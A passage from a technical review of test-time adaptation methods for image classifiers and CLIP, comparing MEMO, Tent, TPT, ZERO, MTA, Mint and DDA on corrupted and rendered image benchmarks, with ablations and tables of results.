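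$$-\sum_c p_{ic}\log p_{jc} = H(p_i) + \sum_c p_{ic}\log\frac{p_{ic}}{p_{jc}}$$

All three losses therefore contain the same mean entropy and differ only in how heavily they penalise disagreement between views. Averaging the views' own entropies adds no such penalty. In the three-class example, the penalty is 0.019 under marginal entropy and 0.060 under pairwise cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10-C, marginal entropy did best, by 0.4 points. None of these experiments tested a loss that rewards agreement without also rewarding confidence.

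### Removing or replacing the views

Zhang and colleagues also took the entropy step on the original image alone by running episodic Tent with a batch of one and single-image batch-norm re-estimation. With this method, the standard ResNet-50 reached an mCE of 70.4, compared with 69.9 for MEMO with 64 views.

Combined with the earlier results for re-estimation alone, this splits MEMO's gain into three increments. The table shows how much each one lowers mCE on ImageNet-C and the error rate on ImageNet-R.

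| Network | ImageNet-C: new statistics | ImageNet-C: entropy step, no views | ImageNet-C: adding views | ImageNet-R: new statistics | ImageNet-R: entropy step, no views | ImageNet-R: adding views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| DeepAugment+AugMix | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| MoEx+CutMix | 3.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| RVT*-small | 1.4 | 0.1 | 7.3 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 7.1 |

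For the ResNet-50s on corrupted images, the new statistics matter most and the views add less than one mCE point. On renditions, the views matter more. For the transformer, the views account for more than 80% of the gain on both sets.

Without augmented views, the entropy step favours the class that already leads, so it can change an answer only as a side effect of updating shared parameters.

This ablation probably changed more than the views. MEMO tunes every parameter, while Tent normally tunes only the scales and shifts of normalisation layers. RVT*-small has few batch-normalisation layers, and letting Tent tune all of its parameters in the main comparison lowered mCE by about two points. Part of the 7.3 points may therefore come from tuning more parameters. A cleaner test would tune the same parameters with and without views.

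The loss experiment avoids this problem because it changed only the loss, not the views or the parameters being adapted. On the transformer, minimizing the entropy of each view's prediction separately gave an mCE of 41.2, close to MEMO's 40.6. Any benefit from the views there therefore depends very little on rewarding agreement between them.

The type of augmentation also had a fairly small effect. Zhang and colleagues replaced AugMix with random crops and mirror images on the ResNet-26. The error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 19.6% to 20.2%, so MEMO kept about four fifths of its gain. On uncorrupted images, the simpler augmentations did slightly better, with errors of 7.2% against 7.3% on CIFAR-10 and 14.6% against 14.7% on CIFAR-10.1. The network had been trained with crops and mirror images, which may have given them an advantage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AugMix could have a larger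 advantage on networks trained with strong augmentation, but they did not run this comparison on those networks.

AugMix has no general advantage on CLIP either. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared AugMix with crops and mirror images in test-time prompt tuning. Accuracy on ImageNet-A was 52.0% with AugMix and 53.8% with crops and mirror images, while on ImageNet-R both gave about 76.5%. The comparison did not include corrupted photographs, where AugMix had its advantage on the ResNet-26.

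*Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Shu, Nie and colleagues, 2022) introduced a filter that keeps only the augmented views whose predictions have the lowest entropy. The filter was designed for CLIP and intended to remove random crops that miss the object, but the paper also added it to MEMO on a standard ResNet-50. Keeping the most confident 70% of views raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 41.3% to 41.9%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, keeping half of them raised it from 77.2% to 77.7%. Stricter filters helped more, but the gains with MEMO were small compared with those on CLIP.

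### The stages of a CLIP pipeline

In November 2026 Sukumar and Thayasiyam published an audit of methods that use this filter. The methods share most of a sequence of steps:

1. Make 64 views of the test picture by random cropping and mirroring.
2. Select the views with the most confident predictions, usually the top 10%.
3. Aggregate the selected predictions into one, by averaging or voting.
4. In some methods, take a gradient step that lowers the entropy of the average.

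Published comparisons often change more than one of selection, aggregation and the gradient step at once. The audit varied each one while holding the other two fixed.

Prompt tuning leaves CLIP's image encoder unchanged, so each view has the same features before and after the adaptation step. Sukumar and Thayasiyam computed these features once and reused them in every comparison, so no version could score better because of luckier crops.

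They compared versions with McNemar's test, which looks only at the pictures that exactly one of the two versions classifies correctly. If a change corrects 60 pictures and spoils 30, the test asks how often 90 fair coin tosses would split so unevenly. Pictures that both versions get right, or both get wrong, carry no information about the difference. For CLIP with a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), the audit reports these effects on ImageNet-A:

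| Stage | Effect on accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Selecting views | +18.94 |
| Aggregation rule | +2.13 |
| Gradient step | −0.03 |

Only part of the 18.94-point gain from selection seems to be an improvement over ordinary CLIP. In the audit's main comparison, the average of the selected views scored 59.6% on ImageNet-A, so the version without selection probably scored about 40.7%. Shu and colleagues measured 47.9% for the same type of CLIP on the original images. If these figures are comparable, about seven points of the gain only undo the harm from poor crops, and the other twelve are an improvement over ordinary CLIP.

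The effect of the gradient step is close to zero, but the audit cannot rule out a small one. Sukumar and Thayasiyam note that with 2,000 images per dataset, their comparisons cannot detect differences smaller than about half a percentage point. Even an effect of that size would be far smaller than the effect of selection.

The step moved the prompt by about a quarter of the length of one word's vector, so it was not simply too small to matter. An Adam-type optimiser that restarts on each picture takes a first step of almost the same size whatever the size of the gradient. Sukumar and Thayasiyam attribute the lack of benefit partly to the step's direction, which favours classes that already lead the average.

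Selecting views produces more of the gain than any other stage, and it could still improve a great deal. In 49% to 73% of the remaining errors, at least one view gave the right class. On those images, ranking views by low entropy was no better than chance. It put a correct view above an incorrect one 50% of the time, compared with 79% over all images.

To avoid a circular result, Sukumar and Thayasiyam used half of each picture's views to identify these errors and the other half to test the ranking. Selecting views by entropy classified 20.2% of the pictures correctly, while selecting them at random classified 17.2% correctly. Selecting them with the true labels reached 84.0%. No deployable method can match that figure, but it shows how many useful views the entropy filter misses.

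### More views or more gradient steps

Huang and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in June 2026 by comparing how much CLIP gains from a stronger update with how much it gains from more or better views. Besides prompt tuning, they tested prototype shifting, which leaves the prompt unchanged and learns a small correction to the feature vector that represents each class. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-A with 64 views.

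| Gradient steps per picture | Prompt tuning (%) | Prototype shifting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| 2 | 53.7 | 58.9 |
| 5 | 54.9 | 59.2 |
| 10 | 56.0 | 59.2 |
| 20 | 56.1 | 59.2 |

Prompt tuning scored 4.1 points higher with twenty steps than with one, but took 15 times as long. Most of that gain came in the first five steps. Prototype shifting gained only 0.7 points.

With a single step, increasing the number of views raised accuracy by 3.8 points for prompt tuning and 7.5 for prototype shifting. Using only the most confident tenth of the views instead of all 64 had a similar effect, raising accuracy from 49.1% to 52.0% for prompt tuning and from 50.8% to 58.5% for prototype shifting. Filtering by the highest class probability worked nearly as well as filtering by entropy.

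For prototype shifting, adding views clearly produces a larger gain than adding steps. For prompt tuning the two gains are about equal, with 3.8 points from views and 4.1 from steps, so Huang and colleagues' conclusion that views produce the larger gain is too strong for that method.

Shu and colleagues had found even less benefit from extra steps. With a CLIP built on a ResNet-50, a second step raised average accuracy over several test sets by 0.4 points, and later steps added nothing significant. Accuracy did rise with the number of views, up to about 64.

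Raising the learning rate did not match the gain from taking more steps. Doubling it from 0.005 to 0.01 raised prompt tuning's accuracy to 52.7%, but at 0.05 accuracy fell to 47.4%, slightly below unadapted CLIP. A learning rate of 0.0001 gave 48.1%, almost the same as unadapted CLIP on the original pictures.

That last figure helps explain why extra steps gained four points here, although the audit found no benefit from a step. Prompt tuning, like MEMO, normally takes its final answer from the original image, so its accuracy should approach that of ordinary CLIP when the learning rate is close to zero, and it did. If the answer came from the average of the selected views, accuracy would already be high without any update.

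The audit scored the average over the views, which uses their information directly. A prediction on the original image can use that information only through the changed prompt, and each further step can transfer a little more of it. In the same benchmark, ZERO voted over selected views without any gradient step and scored 56.1%, the same as prompt tuning after twenty steps. The two methods used different filters, so the exact match is partly luck, but it suggests that the extra steps mainly brought the prediction on the original image closer to the one the views already gave.

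### MEMO's step and the two readouts

The audit also tested MEMO's own step, which involves no selection and changes the model's parameters instead of the prompt. Sukumar and Thayasiyam tried two groups of parameters and nine learning rates spanning four orders of magnitude. The step improved the averaged prediction in none of the 54 configurations, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement, at least for the models they studied.

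This can be consistent with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who measured a different prediction. On CIFAR-10-C, the gradient step alone lowered their ResNet-26's error on the original image by 2.9 points, whereas the audit measured the error of the averaged prediction. Plain averaging alone, with their network unchanged, lowered error by 2.6 points. The gradient step could therefore have improved the prediction on the original image without improving the average.

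Experiments by Shu and colleagues show that prompt tuning can improve predictions on the original image even when the average over augmented views is poor. On ImageNet-R, CLIP with a ResNet-50 classified 56.2% of the original images correctly. Averaging over unfiltered views lowered accuracy to 51.3%, while prompt tuning without the filter raised it from 56.2% to 57.5%. These results don't include the accuracy of the average after tuning.

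The models also differ. When Shu and colleagues lowered marginal entropy by tuning different parts of CLIP, tuning the prompt gave the largest gain and tuning the image encoder gave the worst result, even though they searched for good settings for each part. MEMO on a ResNet has only an image network to adjust. A step that damages CLIP's image features might still help a classifier trained on ImageNet alone, so the 54 failures may have more to do with CLIP than with MEMO.

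The test sets differ too. The audit's 15 datasets include renditions, sketches, satellite images and several specialised collections, but no artificially corrupted photographs. The audit's result explains RVT*-small's performance on ImageNet-C least well. Its mCE was 48.0 with re-estimated statistics and 53.0 with plain averaging, but 40.6 with MEMO. If MEMO's adaptation step had only made the prediction on the original image as good as the average, the mCE would probably not have improved so much, so the step may well have improved the average too.

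One experiment on ImageNet-C could settle the question. For every image, it would record four predictions, one from the original image and one averaged over the augmented views, each before and after MEMO's step. All four would use the same batch-norm statistics, such as those from single-image re-estimation, and the same 64 AugMix views. For the standard ResNet-50, the original-image results already exist, with an mCE of 71.4 before the step and 69.9 after it, but both results for the averaged predictions are missing.

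If the average stays the same after the step, the audit's finding extends to corrupted images, and MEMO's step is useful only with the original-image readout. If the average improves, the 0-of-54 result does not hold for classifiers of this kind. If the average is already at or below 69.9 before the step, plain averaging with corrected statistics would make the step unnecessary.

MEMO already computes the average prediction before the adaptation step and the original-image prediction after it, so the test needs only 65 more forward passes per image. Part of the benchmark would be enough. With 2,000 photographs for each of the 15 corruptions at severity 5, the standard error would be about 0.13 percentage points if the step changes whether the answer is right on 5% of them. The test should include both RVT*-small and a ResNet-50, because the two networks gained very different amounts from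 the augmented views.

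## The same comparison with CLIP

In the ResNet experiments, averaging predictions over augmented views helped on renditions but hurt on corruptions, while MEMO helped on both. Other experiments with CLIP show whether the same pattern holds there, because they include artificially corrupted photographs, which the audit of CLIP pipelines did not.

### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on millions of pictures with captions. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, called an embedding, and training brings the embeddings of a picture and its own caption close together. To classify a picture, the user writes a description of every class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose description lies closest to the picture. With $f$ for the image embedding and $t_c$ for the text embedding of class $c$, the class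 probabilities are

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(f, t_c)/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\cos(f, t_k)/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. At CLIP's usual value of 0.01, a class whose similarity is 0.03 higher than another's is about 20 times as probable.

### TPT, ZERO and MTA

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) is the method most similar to MEMO. It uses the pipeline that the audit examined, which filters the views, averages their predictions and takes a gradient step. In the version by Shu and colleagues, the 64 views are the original image and 63 random crops, and the filter keeps six of them. The gradient step changes only the four vectors that represent the words "a photo of a", and TPT then predicts on the original image.

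ZERO keeps the views and the filter but drops the gradient step. Farina and colleagues set the softmax temperature to zero after filtering, which gives each view's top class a probability of one. Averaging these predictions is the same as counting votes. If two classes tie, ZERO goes through the discarded views, from the most to the least confident, until one breaks the tie. Farina and colleagues tried six other tie-breaking rules and found no consistent difference.

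MTA, short for MeanShift for test-time augmentation, combines embeddings instead of predictions. Zanella and Ben Ayed (2024), in *On the test-time zero-shot generalization of vision-language models*, look for a dense centre $m$ among the embeddings $f_1, \dots, f_B$ of the views. They start at the embedding of the original image and repeat the update

$$m \leftarrow \frac{\sum_{i} y_i\,K(f_i - m)\,f_i}{\sum_{i} y_i\,K(f_i - m)}$$

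where $K$ is a bell-shaped function that gives nearby embeddings more influence. The weight $y_i$ measures how well view $i$ fits in with the others. It is larger for a view close to $m$, and for a view whose class probabilities resemble those of other highly weighted views. MTA alternates between updating the weights and the centre, then classifies the centre as if it were an ordinary image embedding.

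Confidence affects these weights, although Zanella and Ben Ayed present them as an alternative to a confidence threshold. MTA measures how similar two predictions are by multiplying their probabilities for each class and adding the products. Two confident predictions for the same class therefore score close to 1, while two identical predictions spread evenly over 1,000 classes score only 0.001.

ZERO and MTA therefore combine averaging with selection. When Zanella and Ben Ayed gave every view the same $y_i$, accuracy on ImageNet-R was 67.69%, compared with 73.98% for unadapted CLIP and 76.92% with the learned weights. Equal weights also lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on ImageNet-Sketch, but made little difference on ImageNet-A. The equal-weight version is the closest of these experiments to plain averaging, although it still favours embeddings near the centre. For CLIP and random crops, the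 finding that averaging helps on renditions depends on selecting or weighting the views.

### The original claims against TPT

Both papers compare their method to TPT, using CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder, a medium-sized vision transformer. The table gives accuracy in percent. The results for ZERO and MTA, and the MTA paper's results for TPT, are averages over three runs.

| Method | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
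|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | 47.87 | 60.86 | 73.98 | 46.09 |
| TPT, in the ZERO paper | 54.77 | 63.45 | 77.06 | 47.94 |
| ZERO | 61.35 | 64.13 | 77.28 | 48.29 |
| TPT, in the MTA paper | 54.63 | 63.41 | 77.04 | 47.97 |
| MTA | 57.41 | 63.61 | 76.92 | 48.58 |

Most of the advantage comes from ImageNet-A, where ZERO leads TPT by 6.6 points and MTA leads it by 2.8. On the other three sets, the differences are below 0.7 points. On ImageNet-R, ZERO is 0.2 points ahead of TPT and MTA is 0.1 behind. On specialised image sets, such as flowers and aircraft, TPT has a small average lead over both methods. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the gradient step is unnecessary than that voting is better.

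On ImageNet-R, the wording of the class descriptions matters about as much as any of these methods. In Farina and colleagues' comparison, unadapted CLIP reached 77.65% with a standard set of 80 descriptions per class, which is higher than TPT, ZERO or MTA with the single description "a photo of a". Several of the 80 descriptions name kinds of rendition that ImageNet-R contains, such as "a tattoo of a", "the origami" and "a plushie". The gains from the descriptions and the methods partly add up, as ZERO reached 80.75% and MTA 78.33% with the larger set.

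### Why the views make CLIP overconfident

ZERO counts votes because CLIP is overconfident on the views. Farina and colleagues measured the overconfidence on the six most confident crops of each image, on ImageNet and the four related sets. The expected calibration error was below 0.1 for the original images in every set and rose sharply for the crops.

They attribute this to crops that may look unlike anything in CLIP's training data. A confidence filter removes crops with low-confidence predictions but keeps those with high-confidence predictions that are wrong.

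However, the measurement covers only crops that passed the filter, so it doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation. Suppose CLIP's confidence ranges from 0.5 to 0.9 across the crops of a picture, and CLIP classifies 70% of them correctly. Keeping only the most confident tenth raises the average confidence to nearly 0.9, but accuracy may rise only slightly. CLIP then looks overconfident even if its average confidence matched its accuracy over all the crops. Measuring calibration on unfiltered crops would show how much of the overconfidence comes from the filter. Either way, ZERO uses filtered crops, so ignoring their confidence is reasonable.

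### TTABC: over 20 methods under one protocol

The broadest comparison is TTABC, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues released in June 2026. It runs more than 20 methods on CLIP in one codebase and includes ImageNet-C at severity 5. The next table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a selection of these methods, all with ViT-B/16.

| Method | Test images used | What changes | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
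|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | One | Nothing | 73.98 | 25.51 |
| TPT | One | Text prompt | 76.52 | 25.55 |
| ZERO | One | Nothing | 76.67 | 22.95 |
| MTA | One | Nothing | 76.88 | 25.42 |
| Prototype shifting | One | Text embedding of each class | 79.30 | 27.43 |
| OnZeta | Stream | Stored class information | 75.48 | 29.38 |
| ECALP | Stream | Stored image embeddings | 77.69 | 29.76 |
| BATCLIP | Stream, in batches of 64 | Normalisation layers of both encoders | 75.99 | 30.91 |

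On renditions, TPT, ZERO and MTA each gain between 2.5 and 2.9 points. Each result comes from a single run, so the differences are too small to rank the three methods. Their gains are similar to those from plain averaging on the ResNets, which were 1.8 to 2.6 points. But MEMO beat averaging on renditions with every ResNet, while TPT has no advantage over averaging with selection on CLIP.

On corruptions, TPT and MTA match unadapted CLIP, and ZERO scores 2.6 points lower. The methods that use other test images do much better. BATCLIP, which tunes normalisation layers and carries its changes from batch to batch, gains 5.4 points. On the four natural shifts (ImageNet-V2, -A, -R and -Sketch), BATCLIP gains only 0.3 points on average, although it gains 2.0 on ImageNet-R. Huang and colleagues conclude that no single approach suits every shift.

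Methods built for ordinary classifiers did even better than BATCLIP on the corruptions. DeYO reached 34.98%, and SAR, a version of Tent that skips unreliable pictures, reached 31.62%. Plain Tent reached 26.94%, so what a method learns from matters as well as which layers it tunes. On the natural shifts, none of the three gained more than 0.7 points on average.

Some settings in the appendix make the numbers harder to compare. TPT, ZERO and MTA all used AugMix views, while the original papers used random crops on these natural shifts. ZERO also kept the most confident 30% of views instead of 10%. Its accuracy on ImageNet-A was 56.08%, about five points below Farina and colleagues' figure, so TTABC probably understates ZERO's performance there. On ImageNet-R the difference was only 0.6 points. Prototype shifting used class descriptions written partly by GPT-4, while TPT started from the prompt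 "a photo of a". Prototype shifting's lead over TPT therefore doesn't come only from adapting a different part of CLIP.

R-TPT and BCA failed on ImageNet-C, scoring 4.54% and 3.93%, although both beat unadapted CLIP on ImageNet-R. BCA keeps running estimates of each class's features and frequency, based on its own predictions. On the three types of noise it scored between 0.12% and 0.14%, about what it would get by always naming the same class, so its estimates had probably collapsed. R-TPT's score is harder to interpret because its settings include deliberately manipulated inputs during evaluation, and Huang and colleagues do not specify whether they also manipulated the corrupted pictures.

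The benchmark repeats the comparison on a CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder. The view-based methods show the same pattern, gaining 1.2 to 2.4 points on ImageNet-R and changing by less than one point on ImageNet-C. BATCLIP's accuracy falls from 56.12% to 27.59% on ImageNet-R, from 11.26% to 3.20% on ImageNet-C, and from 58.15% to 36.36% even on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-A, BATCLIP also fails with a ResNet-101 but improves accuracy slightly with another vision transformer. This may be because only the ResNets use batch normalisation, but the benchmark does not test this. BATCLIP's gain on corruptions therefore cannot be assumed to hold for every CLIP.

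### Noise hides small gains elsewhere

The ImageNet-C average hides opposite effects on different groups of corruptions. The next table gives the mean accuracy (%) for each group, calculated from Huang and colleagues' results for ViT-B/16.

| Group | Unadapted CLIP | TPT | ZERO | MTA | BATCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 13.6 | 9.4 | 4.0 | 9.1 | 20.4 |
| Blur | 21.8 | 22.3 | 18.8 | 21.6 | 26.2 |
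| Weather | 39.3 | 40.5 | 37.9 | 40.4 | 42.3 |
| Digital | 24.3 | 26.0 | 26.3 | 26.5 | 32.1 |

TPT improves on all 12 corruptions other than noise, by 1.1 points on average, but it loses 4.2 points on noise, which cancels almost all of the gain. ZERO loses 9.6 points on noise, equal to about 70% of the answers that CLIP originally got right. It also loses on every type of blur, but gains 6.4 points on contrast.

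This is nearly the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10-C, where averaging helped the ResNet-26 most on noise and hurt it under strong contrast loss. So the idea that blending copies of a picture reduces its noise does not explain the results for large photographs and CLIP.

ZERO probably suffers most because it takes its answer entirely from the views, which are more distorted than the test picture. TPT predicts on the original, and MTA starts its search there, so bad views have less influence on both. The filter may also contribute. It keeps confident views on the assumption that they are more often right, but under heavy noise CLIP may be confident about views it misclassifies. Running ZERO on noisy pictures with randomly chosen views would show whether the filter is part of the problem.

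### Why one-image entropy minimisation gains so little here

On ImageNet-C at severity 5, MEMO improved ResNet-50 and ViT-Base by about six percentage points each. TPT minimises the same kind of loss on a single image but improved CLIP by only 0.04 points.

The results differ partly because MEMO can change how the network processes a noisy image, whereas TPT can change only the class descriptions, so it cannot recover information that noise removed from the image embedding. On ResNet-50, MEMO also re-estimates batch-norm statistics, which gave most of its gain on corruptions. CLIP's vision transformers have no such statistics, but neither does ViT-Base, so batch norm cannot fully explain the difference.

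Better text embeddings can still improve accuracy on corrupted images when the image encoder is fixed. TTABC includes CoOp, which learns a prompt in advance from 16 labelled ImageNet photographs per class and changes nothing at test time. CoOp reached 28.66% on ImageNet-C, 3.2 points above ordinary CLIP. TPT does not find such embeddings, presumably because the entropy of a few views of one picture contains too little information about which prompt is better. Adding TPT to CoOp raised overall accuracy by 0.6 points and again lowered accuracy on noise.

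Tuning the image encoder gave the worst results in Shu and colleagues' tests, but those covered only natural shifts. Corruptions leave more to correct in the encoder. The most useful missing experiment would tune the normalisation layers of CLIP's image encoder with MEMO's loss, on one corrupted picture at a time. BATCLIP, SAR and DeYO tune such layers successfully, but they learn from thousands of pictures with the same corruption.

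Some of that success comes from using the stream. ECALP and OnZeta leave both encoders unchanged and still gain about four points by storing information from earlier images. BATCLIP is only 1.2 points ahead of ECALP, and the comparison is imperfect because ECALP and OnZeta use several descriptions of each class, while most methods use one. DeYO's 5.2-point lead over ECALP is stronger evidence that changing the image encoder helps.

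### Mint: adapting CLIP to corruption

In *Mint*, Bao, Deng and He (2025) designed a method specifically for CLIP under corruption. They first found that as a corruption became stronger, image embeddings moved closer together, both between classes and within each class. The spread between classes had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy over the 75 conditions of CIFAR-100-C and the clean set.

They explain this with a simple two-class model. Each picture has features that identify its class, with strength $\mu^2$, and unrelated features, such as the background, with strength $r$. A corruption of severity $s$ adds a pattern shared by all pictures, with strength $s^2\delta^2$, and random noise, with strength $s^2 q$. CLIP rescales every embedding to length one, so the parts compete for a fixed total. With many pictures, the spreads approach

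$$V_{\text{between}} = \frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + r + s^2(\delta^2 + q)}, \qquad V_{\text{within}} = \frac{r + s^2 q}{\mu^2 + r + s^2(\delta^2 + q)}$$

For example, let $\mu^2 = r = 4$, $\delta^2 = 2$ and $q = 1$. Without corruption, both spreads are 0.50. At $s = 2$, the spread between classes falls to 0.20 and the spread within classes to 0.40. The shared pattern now occupies part of the embedding that held class information.

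Under this model, views of one picture may also help so little because they all contain the shared pattern, and averaging their embeddings cancels only what differs between them. There is no direct way to tell the pattern from the content in a single picture, but across many pictures it can be identified as what they have in common.

Mint tunes the scale and shift in the image encoder's normalisation layers to push the classes apart again. Because it has no labels, it groups pictures by CLIP's own predictions. For each batch it takes these steps:

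1. Update running averages of the embeddings, one for each predicted class and one for all pictures.
2. Compute the gradient that moves each embedding towards its class average and away from the overall average.
3. Average this gradient with those from earlier batches, and take one step.
4. Predict with the adapted image encoder, using text embeddings shifted slightly towards the class averages.
5. Restore the original encoder, but keep the running averages and the averaged gradient.

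Bao and colleagues prove that, in their two-class model, such a step reduces the weight of the shared pattern. It also raises the weight of the class features if the predictions depend more on those features than on background or noise.

Their experiments use three different CLIP models at severity 5, with batches of 20. The table shows mean accuracy in percent.

| Test set | Image encoder | Unadapted CLIP | TPT | ZERO | Mint |
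|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | ViT-B/32 | 59.0 | 62.8 | 65.3 | 71.0 |
| CIFAR-100-C | ViT-B/16 | 35.8 | 36.0 | 36.8 | 44.1 |
| ImageNet-C | ViT-L/14 | 39.6 | 41.1 | 40.9 | 47.0 |

Mint gains 7 to 12 points over unadapted CLIP. On ImageNet-C, it gains 6.4 points on noise alone. It helps even where most of the predictions it learns from are wrong. On CIFAR-100-C with Gaussian noise, for example, it raised accuracy from 19.7% to 29.4%.

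TPT and ZERO do better here than in TTABC, with average gains on all three sets. On ImageNet-C noise, ZERO still loses 2.9 points, while TPT neither gains nor loses. On CIFAR-10-C noise, ZERO gains 9.9 points. The rule that views do not help CLIP on corruptions therefore holds for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C, but not for every model and test set. The number of classes may matter, since the correct class can win a vote more easily among ten classes than among a thousand, but the three experiments also differ in model and image size.

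Mint learns from the stream and changes the image encoder, while TPT and ZERO do neither, so its lead over them does not show that its loss is better than marginal entropy. Even with one picture per batch, when Mint reached 45.8% on ImageNet-C, its running averages carried information from all the earlier pictures. Mint's main comparison also omits BATCLIP, SAR and DeYO, the strongest methods on corruptions in TTABC, and TTABC does not include Mint. On ImageNet-C, DeYO raised the accuracy of ViT-B/16 by 9.5 points and Mint raised that of ViT-L/14 by 7.4, but these gains do not show which method is better because they come from different models.

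## Failures in streams, small batches and limited time

Mint, BATCLIP and online Tent all learn from earlier images in a stream. In most of the experiments so far, the stream had large batches, classes in random order and one corruption at a time. Real streams often don't meet these conditions. A camera on a car records the same few objects for many frames, the weather changes, and some systems must make a prediction for each image before the next arrives.

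Plain averaging, MEMO and single-image batch-norm re-estimation process each image alone, so batch size and image order cannot affect their predictions, except through any random choice of views. With batch-norm re-estimation over a batch, predictions depend on which images share the batch. Online Tent's predictions also depend on all earlier batches.

This independence makes results stable but not necessarily accurate. On ImageNet-C, plain averaging leaves a ResNet-50 at or slightly below its unadapted accuracy, regardless of image order.

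### Repairing the image instead of the network

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Source*, compared Tent and MEMO with a third approach, which changes the test image and leaves the classifier alone. Their method, DDA (diffusion-driven adaptation), uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures in many small steps. They train it only on the classifier's original training photographs. For each test image, DDA then works as follows:

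1. Add a limited amount of random noise to the image, which hides part of the corruption.
2. Remove the noise step by step with the diffusion model, which moves the image towards the clean photographs it learned from.
3. After each step, compare a coarse version of the result with a coarse version of the test image, and reduce the difference so that the object keeps its shape.
4. Classify the original and the repaired image, and average the two predictions.

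Step 4 is a form of averaging over two versions of one image. It limits the damage when the repair fails, which often happens on fog and low contrast. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5. Swin and ConvNeXt are newer networks than ResNet-50, and T and B mark their smaller and larger versions.

| Network | Unadapted (%) | MEMO (%) | DDA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.7 | 24.7 | 29.7 |
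| Swin-T | 33.1 | 29.5 | 40.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 39.3 | 37.8 | 44.2 |
| Swin-B | 40.5 | 37.0 | 44.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 45.6 | 45.8 | 49.4 |

MEMO lowered accuracy on three of the five networks, so the consistent gains Zhang and colleagues reported do not extend to every architecture. An unsuitable learning rate may explain some of the losses, since Zhang and colleagues needed a different optimiser and a much smaller learning rate for their own transformer.

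DDA's lead over MEMO comes mainly from a few corruptions. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) report both methods' accuracy on each corruption with a ResNet-50. On the three types of noise, DDA averaged 32.2% and MEMO 8.4%, which is unsurprising because a diffusion model learns to remove noise. But MEMO was more accurate on eight of the 15 corruptions, including all four weather effects. Gao and colleagues also tested DDA on ten corruptions that Mintun's group chose to look unlike those in ImageNet-C. DDA raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 25.8% to 29.4%, but lowered Swin-T's by 0.4 points and ConvNeXt-T's by 0.9.

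### Small batches, ordered classes and mixed corruptions

Gao and colleagues then pooled the images from all 15 corruptions into one long stream and ran online Tent on it without resets. They varied the batch size, the order of the classes and the order of the corruptions. The table gives percent accuracy at batch size 1 before the slash and at batch size 64 after it.

| Classes | Corruptions | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-T |
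|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order | Separate | 2.2 / 0.4 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 1.4 |
| In order | Mixed | 1.6 / 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.5 | 0.3 / 1.6 |
| Shuffled | Separate | 3.0 / 7.6 | 0.1 / 43.3 | 0.2 / 48.8 |
| Shuffled | Mixed | 2.3 / 3.9 | 0.3 / 44.1 | 0.3 / 51.9 |

MEMO and DDA keep the accuracies in the earlier table under all of these conditions. Tent never exceeded 3% with a batch size of one or when images arrived in class order. On ResNet-50, even in the most favourable of the four streams, it reached only 7.6%, below the unadapted 18.7%. Tent usually reaches about 43% on this network, mainly because the usual protocol restores the network before each new corruption, whereas it was not restored in this stream.

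On the other two networks, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, Tent beat DDA by 3 to 8 points with batches of 64 and shuffled classes. These results are more favourable to Tent than Gao and colleagues' conclusion that it fails in the more natural conditions. Mixing the corruptions helped slightly on these networks, which use layer normalisation and so have no batch statistics for a mixture to distort.

Batch statistics are probably the weak point in ResNet-50, since batch-norm re-estimation without any gradient steps reached only 10.3% on the mixed stream. A small example shows how mixing corruptions can cause this. Suppose a filter has a stored mean of 0 and variance of 1, and one corruption moves the mean to +2 while another moves it to −2, with the variance within each group still 1. A batch with equal numbers of both has a mean of 0 and a variance of 5. Normalising with these values corrects neither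 shift, because the pooled mean equals the stored one. It also divides every signal by 2.24, which shrinks the differences that help to identify the object to 45% of their size under the stored statistics.

Niu and colleagues tested the three difficulties separately and included MEMO in the comparison. In the first test, all images of one class arrive before the next class begins. The second uses a batch size of one, and the third mixes all 15 corruptions. Their own method, SAR, is a more stable version of Tent. The table shows mean percent accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5.

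| Network | Method | Ordered classes | Batch size 1 | Mixed corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch norm | Unadapted | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| | MEMO | 24.0 | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| | DDA | 27.2 | 27.3 | 27.3 |
| | Tent | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| | EATA | 0.9 | 0.1 | 26.8 |
| ResNet-50, group norm | Unadapted | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| | MEMO | 31.3 | 31.2 | 31.2 |
| | DDA | 35.1 | 35.1 | 35.1 |
| | Tent | 22.0 | 21.5 | 13.4 |
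| | EATA | 31.6 | 36.5 | 38.1 |
| | SAR | 37.2 | 34.5 | 38.3 |
| ViT-Base, layer norm | Unadapted | 29.9 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| | MEMO | 39.1 | 39.1 | 39.1 |
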